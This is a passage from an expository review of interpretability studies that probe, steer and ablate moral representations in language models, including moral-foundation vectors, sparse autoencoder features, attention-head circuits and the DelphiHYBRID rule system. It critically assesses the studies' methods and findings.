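Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, applied the simpler method of subtracting averages to larger models. They studied seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the version of each that its developer had trained to follow instructions. Their texts were six sets of one-sentence scenarios, five for moral foundations (all but liberty) and one for breaches of ordinary convention. They started from a published collection, used a language model to expand each set to about 200 scenarios, and had experts review the results.

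The vector for care is the average hidden state for the care scenarios minus the average for the convention scenarios. This subtraction should remove the part of the hidden state that only reflects somebody doing something odd. It may also remove some of the emotional tone, because the moral scenarios were not consistently more negative than the convention scenarios on a word-based measure of sentiment.

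To test the vectors, Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. A post labelled "care" should score higher on the care vector than a non-moral post. In every base model, all five vectors passed this test in their best layer.

The match with human moral perceptions is loose, although the paper describes it as robust alignment. For authority, the easiest foundation to detect, a post labelled with that foundation scored higher than a non-moral post about 61% of the time in the median base model, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty, the hardest, the figure was 56%. Even these figures somewhat overstate the match, because the researchers kept only posts with clear labels and reported results from the layer that best separated them.

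It is more certain that the vectors come from pretraining, since base models already have them. Reblitz-Richardson found that they form early. In checkpoints of the small OLMo-2, the average cosine between foundations rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000.

Instruction training affects the foundations differently depending on the developer. It made posts about care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and posts about sanctity easier to separate in Mistral-7B, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the Llama vectors more consistent. In the base model, a vector pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers on average, so that labelled posts scored lower than non-moral ones. After instruction training, this fell to 4%.

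Neither study found the theory's two groups. Yu and colleagues could barely separate loyalty from authority in any of the 14 models, and in 12 of them fairness was closer to authority than to care, its partner in the theory. Reblitz-Richardson's cosines for the middle layer show the same pattern, with loyalty and authority the most similar pair and fairness closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). This agreement across different models and texts is better evidence than the test with ten splits. But it concerns how models represent English text, and Yu and colleagues warn against treating such results as a test of whether the theory describes human morality.

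### Sparse autoencoders

A direction built from labelled texts may blend several patterns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses no labels when it rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors:

**h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b**

Each vector d is an SAE feature, f is how active it is, and b is a constant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the training objective, where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state:

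**loss = |h − ĥ|² + α × (penalty for activity)**

The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second keeps most SAE features at zero. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the few most active features. For the sentence "He read his sister's diary", an SAE might rebuild the hidden state mostly from one vector that is active in texts about siblings, one for private writing and one for intrusion. Training doesn't name the vectors, so somebody has to look at the texts that activate each one and decide what they have in common.

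Yu and colleagues used published SAEs for four of their models, some with about 131,000 SAE features. In every fourth layer, they picked the ten SAE features with the highest cosine similarity to each foundation vector. They then searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most. GPT-5.1 described what each feature's passages had in common and assigned the feature to one of the five foundations or "none". Five reviewers who knew the theory checked the assignments and corrected about 8%. The table lists some of the assignments that remained after this review.

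| Typical content of the passages | Foundation assigned | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic accounts of extreme suffering | Care | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Definitions and examples of compassion | Care | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Healthy, low-calorie food | Care | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Assistants and "assistant" job titles | Authority | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| The quality of evidence in studies | Fairness | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
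| Christian education for children | Sanctity | Llama-3.1-8B |

The entries for suffering and compassion are plausible moral features, or close to it. The ones for food and job titles look like ordinary topics assigned to the nearest foundation. Even the suffering feature may track terrible events rather than wrongful acts, since one of its top passages describes rabbits dying of a parasite, where nobody has done anything wrong. The paper also contradicts itself on at least one SAE feature, which its text describes as tracking emotional distress and its table lists as organizational management, under authority.

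Most of the assignments are to care and authority, and none are to loyalty. Yu and colleagues think their sample of documents was too small to reveal SAE features for loyalty.

### Steering

Probes and SAEs show what information a hidden state contains. Steering changes the hidden state while the model is running, to see whether its answers change too:

**h′ = h + αv**

Here v is a direction of length 1 and α sets how far to push. If v is the care vector, a positive α should make the model rate compassion as more important, and a negative α should do the opposite. Hidden states are much longer in some models than in others, so Yu and colleagues set α as a fraction of the model's average hidden-state length, from −0.2 to +0.2. They measured the effect using a standard moral questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5.

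In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved in the expected direction and roughly in proportion to the push. The size of the movement varied a good deal. At the strongest setting, the reported slopes imply these shifts:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 points | 0.28 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 points | 0.52 points |

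In the Qwen models, instruction training had the opposite effect and made the answers two to four times less responsive. Responsiveness also differed between moral foundations. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the same push moved answers about authority less than a fifth as far as answers about care. All these results are best cases, because they come from whichever layer gave the steepest reliable response after every layer was tried.

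Steering within this range lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. One of these models scored 26% without steering, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could hardly detect any harm from steering it. Steering along the sum of ten SAE features usually shifted the moral answers further than steering along the foundation vector did, but it also lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's knowledge test score by up to 3.45 points.

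The effects partly carried over to other questionnaires. Pushing the models from authority toward care changed their answers about general values in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, but made their stated politics more liberal, as the theory predicts, in only 4 of 14.

Reblitz-Richardson also steered the larger OLMo-2. Adding a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than text about the others. But the experiment did not include random directions for comparison, so adding any stable direction strongly enough might have had a similar effect. The largest changes came at steering strengths that moved the hidden states well outside their normal range. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. Only controlled tests can show whether a model normally uses the directions researchers find.

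### Categories chosen in advance

In all of these studies, people chose the categories before they examined the model. A probe for care can measure how well hidden states separate care from neutral text, but it can't show whether care is one of the model's own categories.

Researchers who start with a different list of moral categories find different features. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on the five subjects of the ETHICS dataset: justice, duties, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 84% accuracy for utilitarianism and 95% for virtue. But each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can find a pattern for almost any consistent difference between two sets of texts. Success with both lists is therefore not good evidence that models organize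 morality by both philosophical framework and psychological foundation.

That difference may be in the wording. When Xu and colleagues rephrased the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar result but interprets it more favorably. Each foundation's direction was recomputed from five published scenarios, and the cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.07 to 0.21. Within the published set, directions for different foundations had an average cosine of at least 0.42. So two directions for care from different texts were less alike than typical directions for care and loyalty from the same texts. This is partly because there were only five scenarios per foundation, all compared with the same neutral texts. Still, the care direction evidently contains a lot of information about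 the sentences used to compute it.

The probes therefore also depend on hand-specified categories. These researchers built five or six into their probes, as the designers of MedEthEx built three duties into their system, and a missing category is a problem in both cases. Keeping promises comes first on Ross's list of duties, but it isn't one of the moral foundations, and neither are consent and privacy. A broken promise might count as cheating, which belongs to fairness, or as betrayal, which belongs to loyalty. If a model had a separate pattern for broken promises, neither foundation study would have identified it as separate.

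Grouping the hidden states first and comparing the groups with the theory afterward can reduce this problem. Reblitz-Richardson did this with moral sentences in the larger OLMo-2. On a scale where 1 means the groups match the foundations perfectly and 0 means they match no better than chance, the best layer scored 0.032. A probe can easily read the foundations from the hidden states, but moral sentences differ there mainly in other ways.

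### Do sparse autoencoders escape the problem?

An SAE could in principle find a moral feature that nobody had thought to list, because its training uses no moral categories. Yu and colleagues lost most of this advantage by selecting SAE features for their similarity to the five foundation vectors. They would have selected a feature for broken promises only if it pointed in roughly the same direction as one of those vectors, and GPT-5.1 would then have had to assign it to a foundation or to "none". A more open search would first identify the SAE features that most affect a model's moral verdicts and then look for what they have in common.

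Someone would still have to name the features, and a convincing name is weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic labelling gave plausible descriptions to SAE features from untrained networks with random weights.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only those values. When the SAEs had 131,000 features each and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up hidden states, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

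Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement when they trained 96 smaller SAEs on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. On average, an SAE feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that reappeared in nearly every run accounted for most of the reconstruction of the hidden states. Features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and other surface details, though as a group they covered much the same region of the hidden-state space each time. An SAE feature labelled "betrayal" is therefore much more credible if it reappears in several runs. Yu and colleagues used SAEs that others had trained, and didn't check whether the features on their list would reappear.

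An SAE's size also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that small SAEs miss some features that larger ones contain, while many vectors in a large SAE are combinations of vectors from a smaller one. For example, a small SAE might have one vector for betrayal where a larger one has separate vectors for betraying a friend and betraying a country. They recommend choosing a size that suits the task, so the researcher partly decides how finely to divide betrayal before seeing any results.

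## Does the model use the features that are found?

A probe can read harm from a model's hidden states even if harm has no effect on the model's verdict. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is high when the text sounds approving, and the second is 1 if somebody gets hurt and 0 if nobody does. If the verdict depends only on the first number, a probe could still read harm perfectly from the second, but changing the second number would not change the verdict.

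Real models have plenty of room for information they don't use in a given answer. Their hidden states may record that somebody got hurt because this helps predict the next paragraph, whether or not it affects the answer to a moral question. *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025) therefore uses steering instead of relying on probes. However, strong steering can move hidden states to values that no ordinary text would produce. Activation patching and ablation reduce this problem by using values from the model's own runs.

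### Patching and ablation on one pair

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, use minimal pairs such as this one:

- Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally
- Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally

The model continues each text with a word. Its score for the text is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", minus the total probability of 14 negative ones:

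**S = P(positive words) − P(negative words)**

If the model scores comforting the child at 0.6 and mocking the child at −0.2, the gap of 0.8 measures how strongly its scores favor the better act.

Researchers can apply both methods to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the hidden state of a later one. In activation patching, they run the model on the mocking text but replace one head's output with its output on the comforting text. If the score rises from −0.2 to −0.12, the head's effect is 0.08, or a tenth of the gap. That head must carry some of the difference between the two texts toward the answer.

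Ablation removes a head's contribution in both runs. Setting the head's output to zero could push the hidden state outside its normal range, so researchers often replace the output with its average over many prompts. If the gap then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the model has lost a quarter of its preference.

Patching a head may have a large effect even when ablating it has little, because other heads can do the same job. Ablating a head may also weaken the preference just because it disrupts the model in general, so researchers compare the result with the effect of ablating randomly chosen heads.

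### Readable in the base model, used after instruction training

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report that a model's hidden states contained moral information that the model did not use in its answers. They took 100 fictional events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. For every version, they recorded how strongly the model favored "Yes" over "No" as its verdict, using logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities.

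They compared the base version of Gemma-3-4B with the version Google trained to follow instructions. To see whether the sympathetic or condemning framing could influence the answer, they also measured the cosine between a framing direction and a judgment direction. The framing direction is the average hidden state for the sympathetic texts minus the average for the condemning ones. The judgment direction raises the model's logit for "Yes" relative to "No".

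| | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the framing, at its best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Average change in the verdict, sympathetic minus condemning | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and judgment at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could detect the framing in both models, but the framing changed only the instruction-trained model's verdict. In that model, the condemning texts averaged about −12, a score at which "No" is over 100,000 times as likely as "Yes". The sympathetic texts averaged +0.10, where the two answers are about equally likely.

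The cosine between the framing and judgment directions rose from about 0.04 in the base model to 0.31 after instruction training. This is an 8.4-fold increase, but the ratio is unstable because the base model's cosine is so close to zero, barely above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in a space of this size. Although the rise is clear, a cosine of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, so most of the framing direction is still perpendicular to the judgment direction.

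Interventions on the instruction-trained model gave better evidence of use. At layer 20, copying the hidden state from the condemning text into the run on the sympathetic text moved the answer 89% of the way to the condemning verdict. Copying in the other direction moved it 52% of the way. Konrad and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's general tendency to condemn, which increases the first shift and reduces the second. Ablating ten selected heads cut the average shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04, while ablating ten random heads hardly changed it. The researchers selected the heads using the same 100 events, so the 59% is probably somewhat too high.

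The framing seems to affect the verdict through several directions rather than one. Removing four framing directions at layer 20 reduced the shift in verdicts by 76%, compared with at most 23% for four random directions. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier study of Gemma 3 4B with 40 dilemmas, found that steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in verdicts, so a single direction can be easy to find and still account for little of what the model does.

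Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction training changes how the model uses the framing, not whether the model represents it. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that base models already contain foundation vectors. But a simpler possible explanation is that the base model wasn't answering the question at all. Pretraining doesn't specifically teach a model to answer questions with "Yes" or "No", and the narrow confidence interval around the base model's average shift implies that its answer barely moved on most individual events. One could check this by testing whether the base model can answer yes-or-no questions with obvious answers in the same format.

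The framings also differ in more than tone. In one event from *Game of Thrones*, the servant Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version describes his courage, while the condemning version describes how the family he served used him and left him there. If the question is whether "these actions" were justified, the model may be judging Hodor's actions in the first version and the family's in the second, so a changed verdict may be a response to something morally relevant. In 17 events the sympathetic version made the model less favorable. The wrongdoer tells the story in 15 of those, and a human reader might also react badly to a killer's excuses.

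All ten instruction-trained models in the study favored "Yes" more after the sympathetic texts, with average shifts of 3.6 to 17.75. The study made the comparison with a base model only for Gemma-3-4B.

### How a neuron comes to be called moral

Several research groups have reported "moral neurons" in language models. A neuron is a single unit in the part of a layer that processes each hidden state separately. In *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models* (2025), Sigurd Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon compare pairs of statements that express opposite moral views. In one pair, the first statement is that people "should" always help a stranger in distress, and the second is that it is "acceptable" to ignore a stranger's suffering.

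A neuron counted as moral if it was more active on the moral statement in at least 55% to 60% of pairs and the difference passed a minimum size. This threshold is low, since with 100 pairs, a neuron that favored either statement at random would reach 55% about 18% of the time. The minimum size would exclude some of these neurons, but a large model has hundreds of thousands to test. The statements in a pair also differ in more than their morality, so a neuron that responds to "should" could qualify without responding to kindness or suffering.

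Schacht and Lanquillon then ablated the neurons by setting their activity to zero and had the model write responses. Ablating neurons linked with care made some models' responses less empathetic. The researchers scored the responses with a probe trained to distinguish moral from neutral content, which tests whether a text sounds moral, not whether the model's verdict has changed. Some ablations also affected grammar and punctuation, so those neurons did more than process morality.

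Liga and Yu (2025) used closer pairs, such as lying to save lives and lying to save face. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct from one member of a pair toward the other at ten layers, and counted a success when this moved the verdict further than steering usually moved answers to neutral prompts. At the strongest setting, 20.1% of the 284 pairs met this threshold, compared with at most 3.5% at any other setting. But they had set the threshold using weaker steering, so the higher rate may partly reflect an easier test.

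Other studies choose neurons differently. Su, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, look for neurons that respond differently to opposite descriptions of a value. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) labels neurons using automatically generated descriptions of what activates them. Methods like these could select a neuron that responds to approval of any kind. The usual neutral controls, such as sentences about the weather, don't rule this out because they don't involve judging anyone's conduct.

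Liga and colleagues show that comparing moral pairs only with neutral ones can mislead. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads (86%) had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones, and so would count as moral by this test. The average head's effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. When the researchers instead compared moral pairs with pairs about other norms, using the same sentence frame and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03, which means that nearly all of the apparent specialization in morality came from the choice of controls.

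### Three explanations for one answer

The sentence about the crying child concerns a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A head that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote pairs that vary them separately:

| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
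| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Evidence | Verifying a statistic before citing it | Trusting a statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | A harvest after steady rain | A harvest after severe drought |

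Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing each pair's intended category. They said which version was better and scored, from 0 to 3, how far the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. The researchers kept 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. The average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms, so the annotators clearly saw the intended contrast.

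Each pair appeared once with "morally" at the end and once without it. Both prompts began with the same two sentences, one describing a sunny day at the beach as good and the other a flat tire as bad, to encourage the model to continue with a word of praise or blame. If a set of heads responds to moral content, it should matter more for moral pairs than for other pairs, with or without "morally". If it responds to norms in general, it should matter equally for a moral example such as mocking a child and a non-moral one such as avoiding a host. If it responds to the word "morally", it should matter much less when that word is missing.

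The tests covered 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers had already used an older set of moral pairs to find the ten heads that looked most moral. They measured each head by its share of the total effect on a pair:

**share = |effect of the head| / Σ |effects of all heads|**

Using shares corrects for the fact that nearly every head has a larger effect on some kinds of pair than on others. The researchers then divided the ten heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about other norms. A ratio of 1 means that the heads have the same average share on both.

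With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio across the 14 models was 1.00, with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided beforehand that an interval falling between 0.8 and 1.25 would show no meaningful preference for moral content, and both intervals did. The heads weren't just detecting the word "morally", since their share without it was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

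The two introductory sentences matter slightly. Without them, but with "morally" kept, the ratio rose to 1.12, a small lean toward moral pairs. It was still 1.08 when the researchers replaced "morally" with "socially", so most of that lean doesn't depend on a moral word.

### What happens without those heads

Patching shows that the ten heads can shift a verdict. The next table shows how much of a model's preference for the better version disappears when the researchers ablate these heads. The figures are medians across the 14 models. Those for random heads are the average or typical loss from ablating ten other heads.

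| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, ending in "is morally" | 23% | 28% | 1% |
| Introduction, ending in "is" | 18% | 21% | 1% |
| The phrase and "is", with nothing else | 24% | 22% | 2–3% |
| "Is the following good or bad?" | 30% | 35% | 3–4% |
| A choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% | 5–7% |

The rows use different scoring methods, so small differences between them mean little. In most of these prompts, the models relied on the heads about as much for judgments of manners or evidence as for moral ones. The results for choosing between two options are weaker evidence, because disabling the ten heads did more damage than disabling every random set in only six models for moral pairs and seven for other norms.

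The same heads also mattered for text the researchers hadn't written. The researchers tested the model on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half acceptable and half unacceptable. Ablating the ten heads removed 37% to 39% of the average difference between the two groups' scores, depending on the prompt, while ablating random heads removed 1% to 3%.

The models could still usually distinguish acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones after the ablation. A randomly chosen acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one 89% to 93% of the time before the ablation and 84% to 87% of the time afterward. Removing the heads made the verdicts much weaker but changed the ranking of scenarios only a little, so other parts of the model evidently carry enough information to separate most good acts from bad ones. The test also can't show that the heads are specific to morality, because it used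 only moral scenarios from ETHICS.

Liga and colleagues call the heads part of a general evaluation circuit, and a further test suggests that even "normative" is too narrow a name for them. They wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but nobody's conduct is at issue. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms, so the heads may be responding to whether things go well or badly for someone.

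A model that uses the same heads for morality and manners may still perform a different calculation for each, since a head could pass on different information in each case while accounting for an equal share of the effect. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell exactly what each head computes, and that a separate moral calculation could run in the same layers.

These results also bear on Konrad and colleagues' claim that their pathway is specific to moral content. As evidence, they showed that positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather hardly aligned with the judgment direction at layer 25. This rules out a response to pleasant language in general, but the pathway may still respond to norms in general. Testing it on sympathetic and condemning accounts of bad manners or careless reasoning could show whether it does.

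The studies also give different impressions of base models. All seven base models that Liga and colleagues tested usually favored the better version of a pair, and the effects were divided among their heads much as they were in the instruction-trained versions. So models don't need instruction training to use moral information in a verdict, at least when they complete a sentence instead of answering a question.

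### What the SAE features were responding to

The same study tested SAE features that looked moral. In each of 14 SAEs, trained on seven of the models, the researchers found between 37 and 222 features whose activity changed more between the two versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair. Far fewer features distinguished moral pairs from pairs about other norms, which suggests that most of the features responded to norms in general.

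That conclusion was wrong. The moral and normative prompts both ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral prompts ended in "is typically". The researchers swapped the prompts' endings to separate content from wording, then measured the average activity of 91 features from one SAE in Llama-3.2-1B.

| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or a similar word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
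| Other norms | 0.108 | Not tested |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Replacing "morally" with "typically" reduced the features' activity on the moral prompts by 95%. Neutral prompts ending in "morally" activated the features nearly as much as prompts about other norms did. The features depended mainly on the last word and, to a lesser extent, on moral content.

The pattern held on the new pairs in all 14 SAEs. When the prompt ended in "morally", the features were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones, even though it makes little sense to call a harvest morally good or bad. A researcher who looked only at moral prompts could easily have labelled these features "moral judgment".

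There is also a limit on what any of these SAEs could show. An SAE may rebuild two hidden states fairly well and still lose the difference between them. If d is the true difference between a pair's hidden states and d̂ is the difference between the rebuilt versions, the fit is:

**R² = 1 − |d − d̂|² / |d|²**

A perfect SAE would score 1, and one that produced the same reconstruction for both texts would score 0. On the original pairs, the median score across the 14 SAEs was 0.04, with a range from −0.27 to 0.38. Scores were low because the two versions of a pair have very similar hidden states. In the SAEs the researchers examined closely, the difference between the two states was smaller than the ordinary error in reconstructing each one.

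The absence of a moral SAE feature is weak evidence about the model. However, removing some of the features that were found did affect its moral judgments. The researchers chose features using half of the pairs and removed them when testing on the other half, without "morally" in the prompt. In four of the ten SAEs tested, this reduced the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair by 5% to 10% and changed other judgments less. The removed features included some for words such as "stealing" and some for ordinary punctuation.

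### Information about which norm applies

The models represent the difference between morals and manners. Liga and colleagues gave the models each phrase followed by "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words such as "ethics", "safety", "politeness", "beauty" and "evidence". After five worked examples, every model gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. Without examples, they did so for 54% to 76%.

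Even when the prompt didn't ask which standard was relevant, a classifier could identify it from the output of the ten located heads with a median accuracy of 83%. It did just as well with ten random heads. The ten located heads therefore carry information about whether an act is immoral or merely rude, but this doesn't make them more important for moral verdicts than for other verdicts.

To see whether the information affects verdicts at all, the researchers removed a direction from the hidden state:

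**h′ = h − (h · v)v**

Here v is a vector of length 1, and h · v is how far the hidden state extends along it. After the subtraction, h′ has no component in that direction. In this experiment, v pointed toward words for morality and away from words for the other standards. The researchers derived it from the vocabulary rather than from their pairs, so it couldn't have fitted the test pairs by chance. They also tried replacing it with the direction for safety.

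They ran this test on the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. In seven of them, removing or replacing the direction weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%. The effect on judgments about other norms was about half as large or absent, and descriptive judgments barely changed. The models therefore use the information a little, though this specific effect mostly disappeared when the prompt included the word "morally".

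The effect may be this small partly because of the question the model was asked. Mocking a child and avoiding your host are both bad, so a model can judge both correctly without distinguishing immorality from rudeness. The distinction would matter more if the model were asked whether the act would still be wrong had everyone present agreed to it. Liga and colleagues cite the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention partly by whether their wrongness depends on authority. If a model used its information about standards only for questions that require this distinction, these tests would show little use of it.

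The researchers also wrote "twin" pairs, in which only the person at risk changes. For example, one describes driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other describes not fastening your own. The models judged the risk to the child more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none. But ablating the neurons that had seemed specifically moral weakened both judgments about equally, so those neurons were mostly tracking the kind of situation rather than whether it endangered someone else.

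### Particular duties and their weights

None of these experiments recovers anything like Ross's list of duties. Liga and colleagues' moral pairs vary harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty, a list fairly close to Ross's, but their main analysis pools them into one category. So the 2% to 11% is the effect of information that something is a moral matter, not the weight of harm or of a broken promise.

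Reblitz-Richardson comes closer by removing the direction for one moral foundation at a time in the larger OLMo-2. At every layer tested, this harmed the model's continuations about that foundation more than it affected those about other foundations. But like the steering tests in the same paper, the experiment had no random directions for comparison. It also measured how well the model continued a text about, say, fairness, and a feature could matter for that without affecting any verdict.

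Other researchers look for whole styles of moral reasoning. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) pairs each style of reasoning with each verdict, so that appeals to rules and appeals to outcomes can each support either answer. Without this design, a direction for "reasons from rules" might just be a direction for "says no". In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci trace points where a model's processing for different ethical frameworks diverges. Blocking the other branches at those points made the model reason more often in the chosen framework.

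*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* covers six moral systems in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each system had its own direction, but the directions lay in a small shared space related to endorsement, and one could partly substitute for another when the researchers intervened. This resembles the general evaluation circuit in smaller models, which suggests that the circuit isn't limited to models of that size. The shared space already existed in base models, and the first stage of instruction training, which used example answers, changed it more than later training on preferences did.

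Measuring the weight of a particular duty would take a different experiment. Suppose a scenario has four versions, which vary whether an action breaks a promise and whether it prevents an injury. Researchers could remove the model's information about the promise from each version and measure how much the verdict changes. If the change were the same with or without the injury, the promise would act like a term in a weighted sum. If the change disappeared when the action prevented an injury, the model would be using something closer to a threshold or an exception. The researchers would also have to show that the direction they removed represented promises and not just the word "promise".

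Most of the tests described here measure a model's next word or its choice between two labels. Liga and colleagues used short English phrases. They gave even instruction-trained models plain text without the usual chat format, so their results show how the models complete sentences, not how they advise people. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may compare duties over many sentences, and an intervention just before the final word could miss most of that reasoning.

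None of these studies examines a frontier model. Activation patching requires access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers work with models whose weights are public. The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini could run the same tests on their own models, with pairs about manners and prudence as controls.

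## Can chosen and learned features be combined in one system?

Several research groups have tried to build systems that combine the readability of hand-specified features with the coverage of learned ones. Their designs differ in which steps of the judgment people specify and which a model learns. The table compares five of these designs. Delphi's designers built the first two, DelphiHYBRID and Delphi+, as extensions of it.

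| Design | Naming the features | Detecting them | Combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelphiHYBRID | People choose ten moral rules to add to what Delphi learned | Language models and keyword counts | A fixed procedure |
| Delphi+ | Learned, from examples that people selected | Learned | Learned |
| A language model rates, a rule decides | People or the language model | The language model | An explicit formula, often with fitted weights |
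| Training on written principles | People, in words | Learned | Learned, sometimes with a written order of priority |
| A reward model built on SAE features | Learned, then labelled by another model | Learned | A weighted sum with fitted weights |

The part of a combined system that people can read is useful only if the system's judgment depends on it and its features mean the same thing in new cases as in old ones.

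### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues built DelphiHYBRID to fix mistakes like Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs. Its ten rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the morality that most thoughtful people already use. Jiang and colleagues don't endorse Gert's theory and say other sets of rules would work too.

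Suppose the input is "shooting a bear to save your child". The system splits it into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and GPT-3 writes paraphrases such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Delphi then labels the original, each paraphrase and each part as positive, neutral or negative.

Gert's rules need information that the input may leave out. To supply it, COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of everyday knowledge, generates guesses about what happened before and after the event and how other people would see it. If the event is killing a bear, the guesses might be that the person needed a gun, wanted protection and seems brave. A program counts the words in these guesses that relate to each rule, and the rules turn the counts into further judgments. For example, an act of killing is probably neutral if the guesses relate more strongly to protecting someone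 than to killing.

All these judgments go into a graph, where a line connects any two that conflict logically. The system chooses which judgments to keep by making this total as large as possible:

**total = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ**

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgment i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the judgment's weight. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the system drops at least one of the two and 0 if it keeps both. This is a maximum satisfiability problem. Delphi's judgments of the original and the paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its judgments of the parts and those from Gert's rules have a weight of 1. Dropping a judgment with a weight of 3 therefore raises the total only if it resolves more than three conflicts. The system takes its verdict from the majority of the judgments it keeps.

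Delphi alone rates "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. The graph for this phrase contains ten other judgments:

| Source | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Delphi, on two paraphrases | 2 negative |
| Delphi, on "mass genocide" | 1 negative |
| Delphi, on "achieve a greater good" | 1 positive |
| Rules about killing, impartiality and whether the event is good or bad overall | 6 negative |

Suppose the neutral judgment conflicts with both paraphrases and all six rule judgments. Dropping it subtracts 3 points from the total but adds 8 by resolving eight conflicts, for a net gain of 5. The verdict is negative, as are nearly all the remaining judgments.

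The system didn't need Gert's rules to get this case right. Three of Delphi's five judgments on different wordings of the same act are negative, so a simple vote among them would have given the same verdict.

DelphiHYBRID was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from users of Delphi's public demo, but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rules and how much from the paraphrases and the splitting.

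Several rules together can outvote Delphi, and anyone can look at the graph to see which judgments survived. But each rule responds to keywords in guesses made by another model, COMET. The "Do not kill" rule applies roughly when those guesses contain many words about killing, so it could be applied wrongly if COMET misread a phrase such as "killing time".

### Correcting the examples

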